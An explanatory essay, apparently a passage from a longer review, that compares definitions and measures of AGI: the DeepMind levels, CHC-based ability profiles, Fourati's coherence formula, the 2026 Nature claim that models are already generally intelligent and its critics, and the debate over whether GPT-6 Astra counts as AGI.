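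*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews these and seven other definitions and replaces the single threshold with a scale.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
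| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Models are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English is judged against that of fluent speakers. Morris and colleagues thought that Level 2 came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it. They put the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 because those systems wrote short essays competently but were weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports the same rating for systems from about 2024.

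Morris and colleagues define general intelligence only by what a system can do, so a system could reach any of their levels without understanding anything. They don't count physical tasks, and a system needs a body only if it can't learn a required non-physical skill without one. But they do require it to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has levels of performance but treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system better than people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

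### Ability profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

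| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling what it has learned | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores zero on storing memories because it doesn't keep what it learns from one conversation to the next. Newer models would presumably score higher on several of the other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would also be reasonable, since theirs give speed at simple tasks as much weight as reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that it is also unclear whether a system has to act on its own or may wait for someone to prompt it.

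Suppose a system scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on the tenth. Its average is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90,

the same as for a system that scores 90% on everything, but its minimum is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case themselves. If the missing ability were memory storage, the system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

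Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that includes both the average and the minimum as special cases. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. Low scores matter more as p falls, and Mₚ approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati's overall measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. The system with one zero gets a little under 40% on this measure, while the one that scores 90% on everything still gets 90%. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

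A single zero would make Mₚ zero whenever p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The size of that number affects the results. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 16%, but it would score about 8% if the number were a thousand times smaller.

People who lack an ability are a useful test of such rules. Someone deaf from birth would get few points for hearing, and someone with severe Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, can barely store new memories. If the lowest score decided whether someone had general intelligence, neither would have it, which is clearly wrong. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy similarly compares models' gaps to neurological deficits. But a person who can't form new memories may be intelligent and still be unable to hold most jobs.

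Researchers also disagree about whether to score the model or the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as giving a model a very long prompt because it has no long-term memory. They think these workarounds create a false impression of generality and will fail on tasks that take weeks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a sequel to Google DeepMind's levels, would test the system together with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The choice matters for GPT-6 Astra, which did far better at unfamiliar games when its harness preserved its reasoning. Testing the whole system seems more useful for predicting what it will do, as long as the people in the comparison get the same tools.

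Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, on ten faculties such as attention, learning and social cognition. A system that lags behind people on even one of these would not match the generality of human intelligence. A system that scores zero on only one ability would fail this test, but it could easily qualify as Competent AGI on the 2023 scale, unless the ability it lacked was learning.

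### The claim that models already have general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues conclude that current language models are generally intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already called the chatbots of 2023 AGI because they could do many kinds of tasks, and Morris and colleagues had replied that range is not enough if the answers are unreliable.

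Chen and colleagues begin with the informal test, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Like Rapaport, they argue that we should infer understanding from behaviour in machines, as we do in people. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four authors work, describes three tiers of evidence:

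- **Turing-test level.** This requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level.** This includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level.** This requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

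Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers. However, the tiers don't quite match the definition. Olympiad problems are hard tasks in a few fields, whereas the definition covers almost all tasks, including easy ones. We can usually assume that a person who can do the hard tasks can also do the easy ones, but this assumption is in doubt for language models.

### Parrots, world models and false memories

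In Johnson's summary, the "stochastic parrot" objection includes a prediction that models must fail on truly new problems. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against that prediction, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about meaning.

Critics also say that language models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which he says they don't address. Their requirement places few demands on what goes on inside a system, but the models trained on taxi routes would still fail it, because a single detour ruined most of their directions.

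Chen and colleagues answer the objection about hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently, by pointing out that people also confidently assert false memories. Elisa Freschi replies that models make mistakes of a completely different kind. Another commenter adds that a professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are unpredictable. Some evidence supports this, since agents are often bad at telling which of their attempts failed. These replies don't refute Chen and colleagues, because someone can be intelligent and still judge their own knowledge poorly. But they do identify a difference that matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers.

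### The radio alien and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues think that requiring a body for intelligence reflects a bias towards the human way of doing things. People would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

Daniel Story finds this inconsistent, because the authors define AGI by what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a core human cognitive ability, the alien may be intelligent but doesn't have AGI as they define it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the authors for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. The authors could answer Story by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do, but they would then be claiming less.

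Will Conner's objection is harder to answer. He thinks people who insist that intelligence requires a body care mainly about feedback, because a generally intelligent system must adapt to how its environment responds. Hawking had a body and adapted in this way all his life, and the alien presumably learned from its environment too, so neither example shows that a system could be intelligent without feedback. A better reply would be that models now get feedback from running code and from reinforcement learning, though most stop learning once people start using them.

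Conner also suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals. Chen and colleagues respond with the example of the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. Such an oracle would certainly seem intelligent, but the example doesn't settle whether anything could become that knowledgeable without pursuing its own goals.

### Whether it matters how an answer was produced

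The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Block's lookup table shows that sensible answers don't guarantee intelligence, so the source of the answers is relevant evidence. When a person gives a good answer without a phone, we know a human brain produced it, and we have reason to think it did so roughly as ours would. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit in a shop. A glance is usually enough, but not if we know many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations.

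Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat a language model's outward signs of thought as evidence of thought, because engineers build these models to produce those signs.

Chen and colleagues can accept that the source matters and still defend their conclusion. Researchers can test whether a model's competence is real by altering its tasks or editing its activations, much as someone who suspects that a piece of fruit is fake can cut it open. A model trained on human writing will sound human, so passing a Turing test proves little. But sounding human doesn't make a program run or a proof correct, and Salvaggio accepts that it is hard to distinguish behaving as if one can write code from actually writing it. The objection therefore weakens the first tier of evidence much more than the second.

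Maudlin goes further in a later comment, saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. He assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but we know that models work by statistically predicting tokens. In his view, this is enough to explain their behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. He would accept that a system has AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

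The objection that models only predict tokens is the easiest to answer, because predicting tokens is a model's training task, not its method. The proposed test would also fail any physical system once we understood how that system worked, including people if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

### Jagged intelligence and anthropocentric bias

Researchers call an ability profile "jagged" when a system does very well at some tasks and surprisingly badly at similar ones. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that skill at one thing often predicts skill at related things in people, but not in AI. Fourati notes that psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. We can therefore infer something about a person's other abilities from an exam that tests only a few, but the same inference may not hold for a model.

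Mitchell also describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions. Its accuracy on those photographs would have been a poor guide to how well it would work in a clinic that used rulers differently.

People's abilities are uneven too, but their strengths and weaknesses are easier to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A tool that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if people can't tell which tasks it will help with.

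Mitchell discusses the view of some scholars that a language model is a technology that gives people access to what others have learned, like writing or the library, rather than an individual mind. If they are right, asking whether a model is generally intelligent is a bit like asking whether a library is. The comparison fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits an agent that works out the rules of a new game.

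Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias. One form is concluding that a model lacks an ability when something incidental made it fail, as output limits may have done in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Another is dismissing a model's method just because people don't use it.

The two warnings are compatible, because an unfamiliar method deserves credit if it keeps working when the details change. Claude's second-smallest-number rule for one of the grid puzzles doesn't, but a strange rule that worked for every row would be as good as the human one.

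### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without formally claiming that it was AGI. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thinks "we're there". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he had already said this about earlier systems in March. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more cautious, writing in an essay that AI can only simulate aspects of human behaviour.

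Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus listed ten requirements for AGI and thought Astra met only one or two. It also quotes Brockman as saying that the "AGI era" was beginning, whether one dates it from this model, the last one or the next, a claim too loose to test easily.

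OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* concludes that Astra is closer to the required autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model, since it can do research, update records and troubleshoot software largely on its own. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step work. Without human scores for comparison, these results can't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, and the score on multi-step work gives some reason to doubt it.

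The answer differs under the other definitions. If Chen and colleagues were right about the models of early 2026, Astra is presumably AGI too. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the answer depends largely on whether the notes and earlier reasoning that a harness preserves count as long-term memory. They would probably call these a workaround.

Live Science reports that OpenAI has since abandoned its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

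### What the label leaves undecided

A system can fall short of AGI and still have serious consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive first, including systems that can engineer a pandemic or carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the model discovered and exploited two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. An attack through such a flaw could harm a company even if the model couldn't remember conversations from the week before.

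A system could also meet a definition of general intelligence and still be unfit to work without supervision. Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, so it could be very bad at some of the others. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the *Nature* comment, failed nearly all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Success at separate tasks is also a poor guide to whether a system can do a job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, according to Mitchell, there is a serious shortage of radiologists. She argues that most jobs require people to see how tasks relate to each other and to adapt as things change, abilities that tests of separate tasks don't measure.

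Burnell and colleagues also say that their tests of cognitive ability can't replace testing a system on the work it will do. Before a hospital let an AI system read scans unsupervised, it would need to know how often the system missed tumours in the hospital's patients, and it couldn't learn that from whether the system counted as AGI.
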